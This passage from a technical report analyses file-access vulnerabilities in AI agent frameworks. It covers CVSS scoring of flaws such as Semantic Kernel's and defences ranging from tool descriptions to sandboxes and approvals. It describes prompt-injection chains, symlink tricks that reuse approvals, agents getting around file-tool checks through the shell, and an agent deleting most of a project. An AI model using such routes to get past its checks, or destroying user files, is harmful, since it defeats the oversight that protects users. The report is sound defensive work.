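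Two newer CWE entries deal with generative models. CWE-1427 applies when a program builds a prompt from outside text and the model can't tell that text apart from the developer's instructions. CWE-1426 applies when a program doesn't adequately validate a model's output before using it. CWE-1427 therefore applies when the stranger's sentence enters the same context as Ana's request. If the handler then opens the path supplied by the model without checking it, CWE-1426 and CWE-22 also apply.

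The AI-related CWE entries show that the harmful value came through a model, which CWE-22 alone doesn't. But CWE-1427 fits almost any agent that reads documents from untrusted sources, and developers have no reliable way to make a model ignore instructions in them. CWE-22 points to a few lines of code that a developer can fix quickly. The AI entries are therefore useful alongside a path or link weakness but are poor replacements for one.

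### Where attack catalogues lump file flaws together

MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It lists attackers' techniques, such as prompt injection, invoking an agent's tools and exfiltration through tool calls, rather than mistakes in code. Those three techniques describe the theft of the GitHub token from VS Code quite well, but they would describe it equally well if the agent had read the token from a database. A developer therefore can't tell from them whether a path check needs repair.

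OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The Semantic Kernel chain falls under at least three of its categories: Agent Goal Hijack for the injected prompt, Tool Misuse and Exploitation for the file transfer, and Unexpected Code Execution for the result. Tool Misuse and Exploitation also covers an agent that deletes records with a database tool it was meant to have. GhostApproval's misleading dialogs arguably belong under Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, which also covers cases where a model persuades a user to do something. Because file flaws are spread across categories that also include other problems, counting the entries in each category doesn't show how common file flaws are.

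Labels of this kind can also be plainly wrong. OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* uses AI-generated text to class GhostApproval as an "AI incident" and lists harm to human or fundamental rights. GhostApproval was a researchers' demonstration with no known victims, so the OECD monitor's "hazard" label would have fitted better.

### Working out a CVSS score

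The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) measures severity on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US non-profit that owns it, requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector too. The vector is a short code for the choices behind the score. GitHub's vector for Semantic Kernel's flaw, under version 3.1, includes `AV:N` for a network attack and `PR:L` for low privileges. The full set of choices is:

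| Metric | Choice | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can be anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attacker can expect repeatable success | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low | The attacker needs an ordinary user's rights | 0.68 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | Nobody else has to take part | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | The harm crosses a security boundary | Selects the formula |
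| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (C, I, A) | High | Serious loss of each | 0.56 each |

The formula first combines the three kinds of harm, then adds a measure of how easy the attack is:

```
Combined harm  = 1 − (1 − 0.56)^3                     = 0.9148
Impact         = 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029)
                 − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)^15          = 6.05
Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85     = 3.11
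Total          = 1.08 × (6.05 + 3.11)                 = 9.89
Base score     = total, rounded up to one decimal     = 9.9
```

The factor of 1.08 applies only when the scope has changed, and the maximum score is 10. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, lists the same scores of 6.0 for impact, 3.1 for exploitability and 9.9 overall.

### Why the official record shows 10

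MITRE's record pairs that vector with a score of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) preserves the record from the day of publication, when it already combined low privileges with a 10. The change history in *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), a page on the tracker CVEFeed, shows no later edit to the vector. The score is therefore unlikely to be left over from an earlier public version.

The Semantic Kernel flaw is scored 10, but its vector gives 9.9, and nobody has published the reason. Somebody may have first judged that the attack needed no privileges, then corrected the vector but not the score. Changing the privileges required from "low" to "none" gives 10, and OSV's *GHSA-8qvf-mr4w-9x2c* (2026) has that vector and score for a path traversal flaw in Mesop, a Python framework for web interfaces. Somebody may also have rounded 9.9 to a whole number. A wrong weight doesn't explain the difference,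 because low privileges count for 0.68 when the scope has changed and 0.62 when it hasn't, and using 0.62 by mistake would give 9.6.

The difference has little practical effect, since FIRST rates all scores of 9.0 and above as critical, but it did reach the press. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* quotes a headline containing "CVSS 10.0".

The right value for the privileges metric depends on the attacker. An employee who misuses a company chatbot needs a login, so the value is "low". Someone who writes a hostile document needs no account, but the victim may have to ask the agent to read it, in which case the score is 9.6. An attacker using a public bot needs neither an account nor a victim's help, and the score is 10. Analysts also disagree about this metric for ordinary software. In NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Trend Micro, Inc. as of 09/05/2025* (2025), a NIST analyst changed "low" to "none" on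 a Trend Micro record after finding that the attacker needed no privileges.

### A smaller gain with a higher score

A flaw in LangChain's prompt loader lets an attacker read certain files. OpenCVE's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.5 and lists it as exploitable over a network without privileges or user interaction. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-34070* gives subscores of 3.6 for impact and 3.9 for exploitability.

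Langroid's tools let an attacker read and write files, which raises the impact subscore to 5.2. OSV lists an overall score of only 7.1 because the vector specifies a local attacker with low privileges, which lowers the exploitability subscore to 1.8. PraisonAI's `multiedit` tool gives an attacker much the same access, and Corgea's *PraisonAI* lists it at 9.1. Langroid's flaw would also score 9.1 if it were classified as a network attack requiring no privileges.

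Langroid's score is questionable because it assumes a local attack. A library's author can't know how other developers will use it, so FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case and to state their assumptions. A developer could reasonably put Langroid's file tools behind a web chatbot. The flaw would score 8.1 if it were rated as a network attack requiring low privileges.

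FIRST also tells analysts to recalculate the score for each product that contains a faulty library. A product that never calls the faulty functions scores 0. Other companies build LangChain into their own software, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) lists Red Hat updates for Ansible Automation Platform 2.5 and OpenShift AI 3.3. Users of those products need Red Hat's update rather than a new copy of LangChain, and LangChain's score of 7.5 may not describe their risk.

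### Network or local, and who counts as a user

FIRST's guide classifies an attack as local if, for example, a browser downloads a document and a separate office program with a flaw opens it. If the flaw is in the browser, which received the data, it is a network attack. The *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* likewise classifies tricking somebody into opening a malicious document as local.

This rule fits agents badly because the same faulty line can score differently depending on which program contains it. PraisonAI's bots receive a stranger's message and read the file themselves, so the attack counts as a network one. An MCP server on a laptop gets its path from an agent that has already read the stranger's text, much as the office program gets its document from the browser, so the attack would count as local. However, the guide also says to choose "network" when the attacker needs a network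 connection to collect the stolen data, as someone stealing files from a laptop usually does. Analysts have struggled with this distinction for years. Tripwire pointed out that the guidance for version 3.0 contradicted itself about malicious PDF files.

The user interaction metric measures whether a human other than the attacker has to take part. Someone who types an attack into a public bot needs no help, so "none" is correct. When Ana asks her agent to summarise a stranger's notes, the attack depends on her request, so "required" seems right even though the request was harmless. The correct value is less clear for an agent that reads incoming mail every hour. Ana does nothing at the time of the attack, but FIRST's definition also mentions processes that a user started, and she may have started the agent.

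NIST's analysts have sometimes corrected the User Interaction metric. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) lists one record that they changed from "none" to "required" because they had identified browsing, link clicking or file interaction. CVSS 3.1 dates from 2019, before LLM agents existed, so analysts have to apply this reasoning to prompt injection by analogy.

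The table shows how much these two choices change the score. The scores for read access and for read and write access assume that no privileges are required and that the scope is unchanged. The last column keeps the other values in Semantic Kernel's vector.

| Attack vector | User interaction | File read | File read and write | Semantic Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | None | 7.5 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
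| Network | Required | 6.5 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Local | None | 6.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| Local | Required | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.2 |

Either change moves a file-read flaw from high to medium severity, because the high band starts at 7.0. A company that prioritises high and critical flaws would therefore patch it later.

Scope is just as arguable. In FIRST's example, a web application lets users change only the files in its own folders, so a flaw that exposes the operating system's files changes the scope. Scope doesn't change when a malicious document opened in a PDF reader damages other files, because the reader has no access rules of its own. A tool with a workspace limit looks more like the web application, and scoring it that way would raise Langroid's score from 7.1 to 8.4. If the flaw were also scored as a network attack that needs no privileges, it would reach 10. Reasonable analysts could differ on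 all three judgements, so the same flaw could score anywhere from 7.1 to 10.

It is also unclear how to score attack complexity when a model may refuse or alter a request. FIRST defines low complexity as repeatable success, but nine of Kennedy's ten attempts on OpenClaw failed. Rating the complexity "high" instead of "low" would reduce a score of 9.1 to 7.4. "Low" is still sensible for a public bot, where an attacker can keep trying, but it is harder to defend when the attacker can get only one document in front of one user.

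### What the number leaves out

The score doesn't show how an attacker reaches a flaw. OSV's entry for PraisonAI's `@file:` flaw, which an attacker can trigger with a chat message, lists a score of 7.5. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3516* (2026) gives the same vector and score to a flaw in PraisonAI's Jobs API, where anyone could submit a job naming a file on the server without having to log in. A filter on chat messages might catch the first attack but would miss the second, which doesn't go through chat.

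A score for a file read usually leaves out escalation as well. FIRST's guide discusses a web server that reveals an administrator's password to anyone who requests it. The password might let the attacker take over the machine, but the analyst doesn't know whether the attacker can reach a login prompt, so the score includes only the loss of confidentiality. The result is 7.5, with the same vector as LangChain's flaw. When flaws are known to chain together, the guide allows an extra score that combines the easiest way in with the worst outcome. A team that runs Anthropic's Git and filesystem servers together would learn more from this combined score than from the servers' separate scores.

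Scores from different versions of CVSS aren't comparable. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2908* (2026) describes another unauthenticated file read in PraisonAI, which remained after an incomplete fix to its MCP handlers. This flaw scores 8.7 under version 4.0, while similar reads score 7.5 under 3.1, but the higher score isn't evidence that the flaw is worse.

FIRST also warns that CVSS measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk. The US agency CISA adds separate labels to help organisations decide how soon to act. In February 2026, it recorded no known exploitation of the Semantic Kernel flaw, judged that attackers couldn't automate the attack, and rated its technical impact as total. For LangChain's flaw, according to the tracker page *CVE-2026-34070* (2026), CISA recorded a public demonstration and judged that attackers could automate the attack, but rated the impact as partial. A team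 whose service accepts prompt configurations from strangers might sensibly fix the LangChain flaw, which scored 7.5, before the Semantic Kernel flaw, which scored 9.9.

Counts of public exploits may also be unreliable. CVEFeed's page on the Semantic Kernel flaw lists eight on GitHub, but these repositories include a set of detection rules, a firewall for agents and a user's profile page, and none of the descriptions mentions an exploit. The count seems to include any repository that links to the CVE number.

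### When is it a flaw at all?

A report gets a number and a score only if somebody accepts that it describes a flaw, and with agents this is often the hardest step. Some argue that a user who trusts a folder, or gives an agent a powerful tool, has accepted what the agent may do with it. Anthropic used this argument against GhostApproval, and Google used it against SymJack. Such decisions apply to individual reports, and vendors sometimes reverse a rejection, as Cursor did with DuneSlide and Anthropic did with its Git server.

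The consent argument has some merit, because an agent with an unrestricted shell can do anything its account can do, and no patch can change that without removing the shell. Sun and colleagues applied the same reasoning when they excluded tools designed for privileged operations, such as one built to run arbitrary commands, because calling such a tool is expected behaviour. They also excluded authentication and deployment settings.

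They judge each tool by its purpose, which can give odd results. They counted bytebot's file-writing tool as vulnerable because a hostile path could make it run commands, even though bytebot's other tools automate a whole desktop. By contrast, FIRST's CVSS rules count only the increase in access a flaw gives an attacker. If an attacker could already open a terminal through the desktop tools, the flaw might add little except administrator rights.

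The other side argues that a stated boundary must hold whatever the model requests. A report on PraisonAI's artifact tools, which Corgea reproduces, makes this case. It accepts that a tool for reading files isn't automatically a vulnerability, then establishes the boundary from PraisonAI's own behaviour. The tools could read an artifact in the base directory, and the listing function left out a file outside it, but the reading functions opened that file when given its absolute path. The argument doesn't depend on what the user or the model intended, and anyone can repeat the test.

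The classification depends on there being a boundary, and developers don't always state one clearly. Langroid's developers evidently agreed that `curr_dir` was a limit, since they added the check, but they could have answered that the setting was a convenience for relative paths.

The boundary test is the better general rule, because users can only consent to what they have been told the product does. A user who enables a shell tool knows roughly what it can do, but setting a workspace directory is a request for a restriction, and trusting the project inside that directory doesn't withdraw the request.

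For the cases in between, FIRST's guide says analysts should score a flaw in whatever configuration it needs, provided that configuration is reasonable. Deliberately disabling a security feature, or using a setting that the vendor says never to use, doesn't count as reasonable. Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* describes `allow_dangerous_paths` as an option for trusted inputs, so a developer who sets it and then loads an untrusted file has little basis for blaming LangChain. Semantic Kernel now has a similar setting, `EnableDangerousFileUploads`. Wiz says it is off by default, which sounds stricter than Microsoft's description of the upload checks as opt-in. Because developers enable these settings in code, a reviewer can see that they chose to allow the risky behaviour.

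## Defences and what each one stops

Developers can block unauthorised file access at several points between the attacker's text and the file. Some controls work whatever the model outputs. A path check rejects `/etc/passwd` whether the request originated with the user or in a stranger's document. Other controls, such as a warning in a tool's description, work only if the model follows them. After studying the flaws in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft concluded that a model isn't a security boundary, which is a good reason to rely mainly on controls that don't depend on the model's output.

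### Fewer tools

The simplest control is to keep a function off the tool list, as Microsoft did with Semantic Kernel's download helper and Anthropic did with `git_init`. This has little downside unless the agent needs the function, as a coding agent needs its file tools.

A short tool list doesn't protect files that the framework opens in its own code. CoreBreak showed that the framework also still has to check each incoming call.

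### Warnings in the tool description

Developers can also try to make the model more careful. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better tool descriptions can do this. The researchers first collected the descriptions of 1,856 tools from 100 MCP servers. Only 7% contained any security guidance, and 65% described only the tool's basic function.

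The SpellSmith software leaves the server's code unchanged. It uses a tool's name, description and schema to estimate which parameters an attacker might misuse, then rewrites the description to name the sensitive operation, the untrusted parameters, the likely weakness types and the requests to refuse. It also adds a reflection step before a call runs, in which the model reconsiders the user's intent, the chosen tool and the arguments, and can change or withdraw the call.

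Shi and colleagues wrote 792 attack prompts for 130 tools on 45 servers, based on known flaws such as command injection and path traversal. They varied the prompts with ten jailbreak techniques, which are ways of getting around a model's refusals. They tested only GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
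|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this kind of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

Reflection alone worked better than the best description alone. With both, only one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded, compared with 506 when there was no defence.

Oddly, the wrong warning worked more than twice as well as a general warning that was true, and almost as well as SpellSmith's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model wary of the tool in general. A wary model may also refuse legitimate requests, but Shi and colleagues report no test on normal tasks, so a model that refused every call would have had a perfect score. A developer would need to know how much normal function is lost before using SpellSmith in a product.

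The attack prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can revise a prompt after a refusal. VIPER-MCP revises its prompts in this way, and with its best prompt-writing model, Sun and colleagues found it about equally successful against all five models they tested. Shi and colleagues claim that SpellSmith withstands adversarial attacks and compares well with code repairs, but they report no experiment testing either claim.

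Because the model may ignore a tool's description, descriptions can only supplement a code fix. An attacker can still exploit the faulty code with better wording or by reaching the handler without the model. Descriptions make sense as a stopgap, however. Shi and colleagues found that maintainers took an average of 37 days to repair a reported flaw, and that unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days. Someone who depends on such a server and can't change its code could use warnings and reflection in the meantime, although these slow down tool calls.

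### Checks before the call runs

Ordinary code can inspect a tool call after the model produces it and before the tool runs. The filter that GitHub recommended for old versions of Semantic Kernel works this way. Sun and colleagues suggest building such checks into MCP itself, using shared software that rejects known attack patterns and limits which sensitive operations each tool can access.

A research design called CaMeL goes further and requires the agent to get a temporary pass from a separate permission manager before any action with side effects. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) claims that this "fundamentally eliminates" privilege escalation through prompt injection, because fixed code grants the permissions. That claim is too strong because, although prompt injection can't make fixed code ignore a rule, the rule itself can be wrong, as the path checks in PraisonAI and Anthropic's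 filesystem server were.

A check at this stage may see only the text of the arguments. It can't tell where a symbolic link leads on another machine, and it may miss a path inside a patch or a shell command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six coding agents and reports that GitHub Copilot's default filter for shell commands has 122 rules and 5,600 lines of code. Even a long list of rules has gaps. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't stop a Python script from deleting them.

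Zhong and colleagues also studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter checked the text of a command and missed what the command would do. Prompt injection played a part in only 21 of the 290, so most of the reports aren't about attacks. Because of this, and because people rarely post about a control that worked, the counts are good evidence of how controls fail but not of how often they fail.

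### Path checks in the handler

The handler can see the disk, so it is the best place for a path check. Sun and colleagues found that developers mostly choose one of three repairs:

- pass a command's arguments separately instead of building one string for the shell
- accept only values on a list
- resolve the path and confirm that it is inside a permitted directory

They consider the first defence the strongest, because it leaves the attacker no command text to alter. It doesn't restrict which files a tool can open, so file tools need one of the other two defences. Those fail if the list is incomplete or if the code changes the path after the check.

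Shi and colleagues examined 41 repairs to MCP servers and found that four left the flaw exploitable. The repairs changed an average of 204 lines, although a few large rewrites may account for much of that.

Confinement can block legitimate work because agents sometimes need files outside the permitted directories. For example, package managers write to shared directories, and many programs read settings from the user's home directory. Users who meet too many refusals may turn a protection off. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

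An agent can still use the shell to bypass a file tool's check, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ring-0 by Default*. Zhong and colleagues found this kind of loophole in 77 of their 290 reports.

### Limits that the operating system enforces

The operating system can restrict a whole process and every program it starts. Seatbelt on macOS, and Landlock and Bubblewrap on Linux, can keep a process away from files outside chosen directories. These limits also apply to the shell and to any script the agent writes. Zhong and colleagues found large differences in how coding agents use them:

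| Product | File tools outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Ask before reading, refuse writes | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Ask | None |
| Gemini CLI | Refuse | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow, with a partial blocklist | On, with fallback |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Refuse | Optional |

"Fallback" means that when a command fails in the sandbox, the agent offers to rerun it outside the sandbox. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of source code from July, likewise found a substantial sandbox in Codex, an optional one in Claude Code and none in OpenCode.

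A sandbox for shell commands does not confine the agent's other tools. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code runs local MCP servers and its built-in file tools outside the sandbox with the user's full access, although the file tools follow permission rules.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) measured how much this matters with 74 scripted attacks on a Mac. The scripts acted as a fully hijacked agent, so no model could refuse. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

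| Defence | All 74 attacks | 15 file system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 15 |
| List of permitted tools and arguments | 66 | 11 |
| The same list and a command sandbox | 56 | 7 |
| ZTAC, Commey's own system | 2 | 0 |

ZTAC puts the whole agent in a sandbox where it can't read or write workspace files directly. The agent has to send each request to a separate program, the broker. The broker works out which file the request would really reach, applies the rules to that file and checks that it is still the same file when it opens it. Programs that the broker starts run in sandboxes with the same rules. Two attacks succeeded, both by disguising a stolen key and sending it to a permitted server.

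Commey designed both ZTAC and the attacks, which favours ZTAC. Eleven of the attacks target approvals and signed requests, which the simpler defences don't have. Excluding those eleven, the command sandbox still failed against 45 of 63 attacks. ZTAC also paused 14 attacks for a person to approve or reject. If that person had approved them all, up to 16 attacks would have succeeded. That is still far fewer than the 56 that succeeded against the command sandbox, which is good evidence that a sandbox should cover the file tools as well as the shell.

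ZTAC also caused some ordinary work to fail. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. One of the failed operations was setting up a Python virtual environment, a routine step in many projects. The prototype runs only on macOS, and Commey expects the sandbox for launched programs to be harder to build on Linux.

Even a perfect sandbox has to let the agent use what its task requires. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that a single legitimate step often needs private data, untrusted text and network access together, so confining one process can't separate them. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes sometimes blocked tests and builds, and that repeated offers to run commands without the sandbox led users to turn it off.

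### Files that run later

Eight of Commey's attacks planted files in the workspace, such as an editor task or a Git repository. All eight got past the command sandbox, which allows writes to the workspace. The harm came later, when a program outside the sandbox used the files.

Files that can contain or trigger commands need a separate rule. According to *Harness Engineering*, Codex keeps `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only even inside a writable workspace. ZTAC refuses direct writes to `.git` and requires approval for changes to shell scripts, automated build files and the settings folders of several editors and agents. Protecting settings folders also addresses Rehberger's warning that one agent could edit another's configuration.

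The list of protected files is hard to complete. Git accepts a folder of any name as a repository if it contains the right files, so Commey's rules look for one of those files instead of the folder's name. Commey also found and fixed two gaps in ZTAC's own rules. A script could write a build file in an ordinary folder and then rename the folder to `.github`. The rule for `.vscode` also missed new files in `.VSCODE`, much like Cursor's earlier problem with capital letters.

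With such a rule, an agent can't set up an automated build or an editor task without a person's approval, though developers often want help with this. The rule also doesn't stop hostile settings that arrive with a repository, as in TrustFall, or malicious changes to ordinary source code.

### Asking the user

Confirmation depends on the user's attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31. A prompt to run `setup.py`, for example, doesn't show what the script will do.

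An approval dialog has to name the real file before the write, as GhostApproval showed, and the approval should apply only to that file. In an early version of ZTAC, a reviewer could approve reading a harmless certificate through a link, and the agent could then point the link at a password file and reuse the approval. Each approval in ZTAC now applies only to the resolved file and works only once.

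Another approach is to interrupt the user less often. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them. While the agent works, YoloFS asks for permission only for sensitive access, such as reading a login key. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS matched the usual success rate of 99% with fewer interruptions. Of the 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and YoloFS held the changes from the other three for review. The user still has to review the changes carefully, which may be difficult after a long session.

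### Watching the host

Monitoring usually detects an attack after a file has been accessed, but it can sometimes warn earlier. Wiz, which sells monitoring software, says its sensor can raise an alert when Git creates a link to a sensitive file, before the coding assistant has done anything. The sensor also reports changes to the list of accepted SSH keys, and can give an alert higher priority if a coding assistant made the change.

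Microsoft recommends looking for signs of attack both in the model's inputs and on the host. For the `eval()` flaw in Semantic Kernel, it also tells users to check for these signs over the whole period between installing a vulnerable version and upgrading. If they find anything suspicious, they should replace every password and token the agent could reach.

Monitoring doesn't restrict the agent, but it raises false alarms that somebody has to deal with, because coding agents routinely start shells and edit settings. Monitoring also seldom catches unauthorised reads.

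### Five flaws compared

In the table below, "prevented" means a correct version of the defence would have stopped the published attack. "Limited" means it would have reduced the damage or worked only some of the time. The row for operating-system limits assumes a sandbox around the whole agent. The Cursor column refers to CurXecute, the flaw in Cursor's list of MCP servers.

Most of these ratings are judgements based on how each flaw works, because nobody has tested every combination. One exception is GhostApproval. Commey reproduced the attack, which succeeded against the command sandbox but failed against ZTAC.

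Path confinement prevents four of the five flaws, and protecting configuration files prevents the fifth. Tool descriptions prevent none of them and are the only defence here that depends on the model behaving well.

| Defence | Semantic Kernel | Langroid | GhostApproval | LangChain `load_prompt` | Cursor configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tools | Prevented: the model can't call the download helper | Missed: the agent needs its file tools | Missed: the agent needs to edit files | Missed: the loader isn't a tool | Missed: the agent needs to edit files |
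| Tool descriptions | Limited: the model may refuse | Limited: the model may refuse | Missed: the file name looks harmless | Missed: no tool call | Limited: the model may refuse |
| Argument checks before the call | Prevented, if the check resolves `..` | Prevented, if the check resolves `..` | Missed: the link's name is inside the workspace | Missed: no tool call | Limited: the list of protected names may have gaps |
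| Path confinement | Prevented: the Startup folder is outside the permitted directories | Prevented: this is the missing check | Prevented, if the tool resolves links and opens the file safely | Prevented, if the loader makes the check | Limited: protects the list in the home directory but not one in the project |
| Operating-system limits | Prevented: the agent can't write to the Startup folder | Limited: the process can still read its own keys and settings | Prevented: login files are out of reach | Limited: the process can still read its own keys and settings | Limited: the command runs inside the sandbox |
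| Protected configuration files | Limited: other write targets remain | Limited: doesn't stop reads | Limited: protects only listed files, and only if the rule follows links | Missed: the flaw only reads files | Prevented: the agent can't add a server |
| User confirmation | Limited: the user must recognise a dangerous path | Limited: the user must recognise a dangerous path | Missed in the tests: prompts hid the target, came too late or never appeared | Missed: loading a file triggers no prompt | Limited: the prompt must come before the command starts |
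| Host monitoring | Limited: may flag the script before the next sign-in | Limited: may flag writes but seldom reads | Limited: may flag the link or the changed login file | Missed: looks like an ordinary read | Limited: may flag the new process after it starts |
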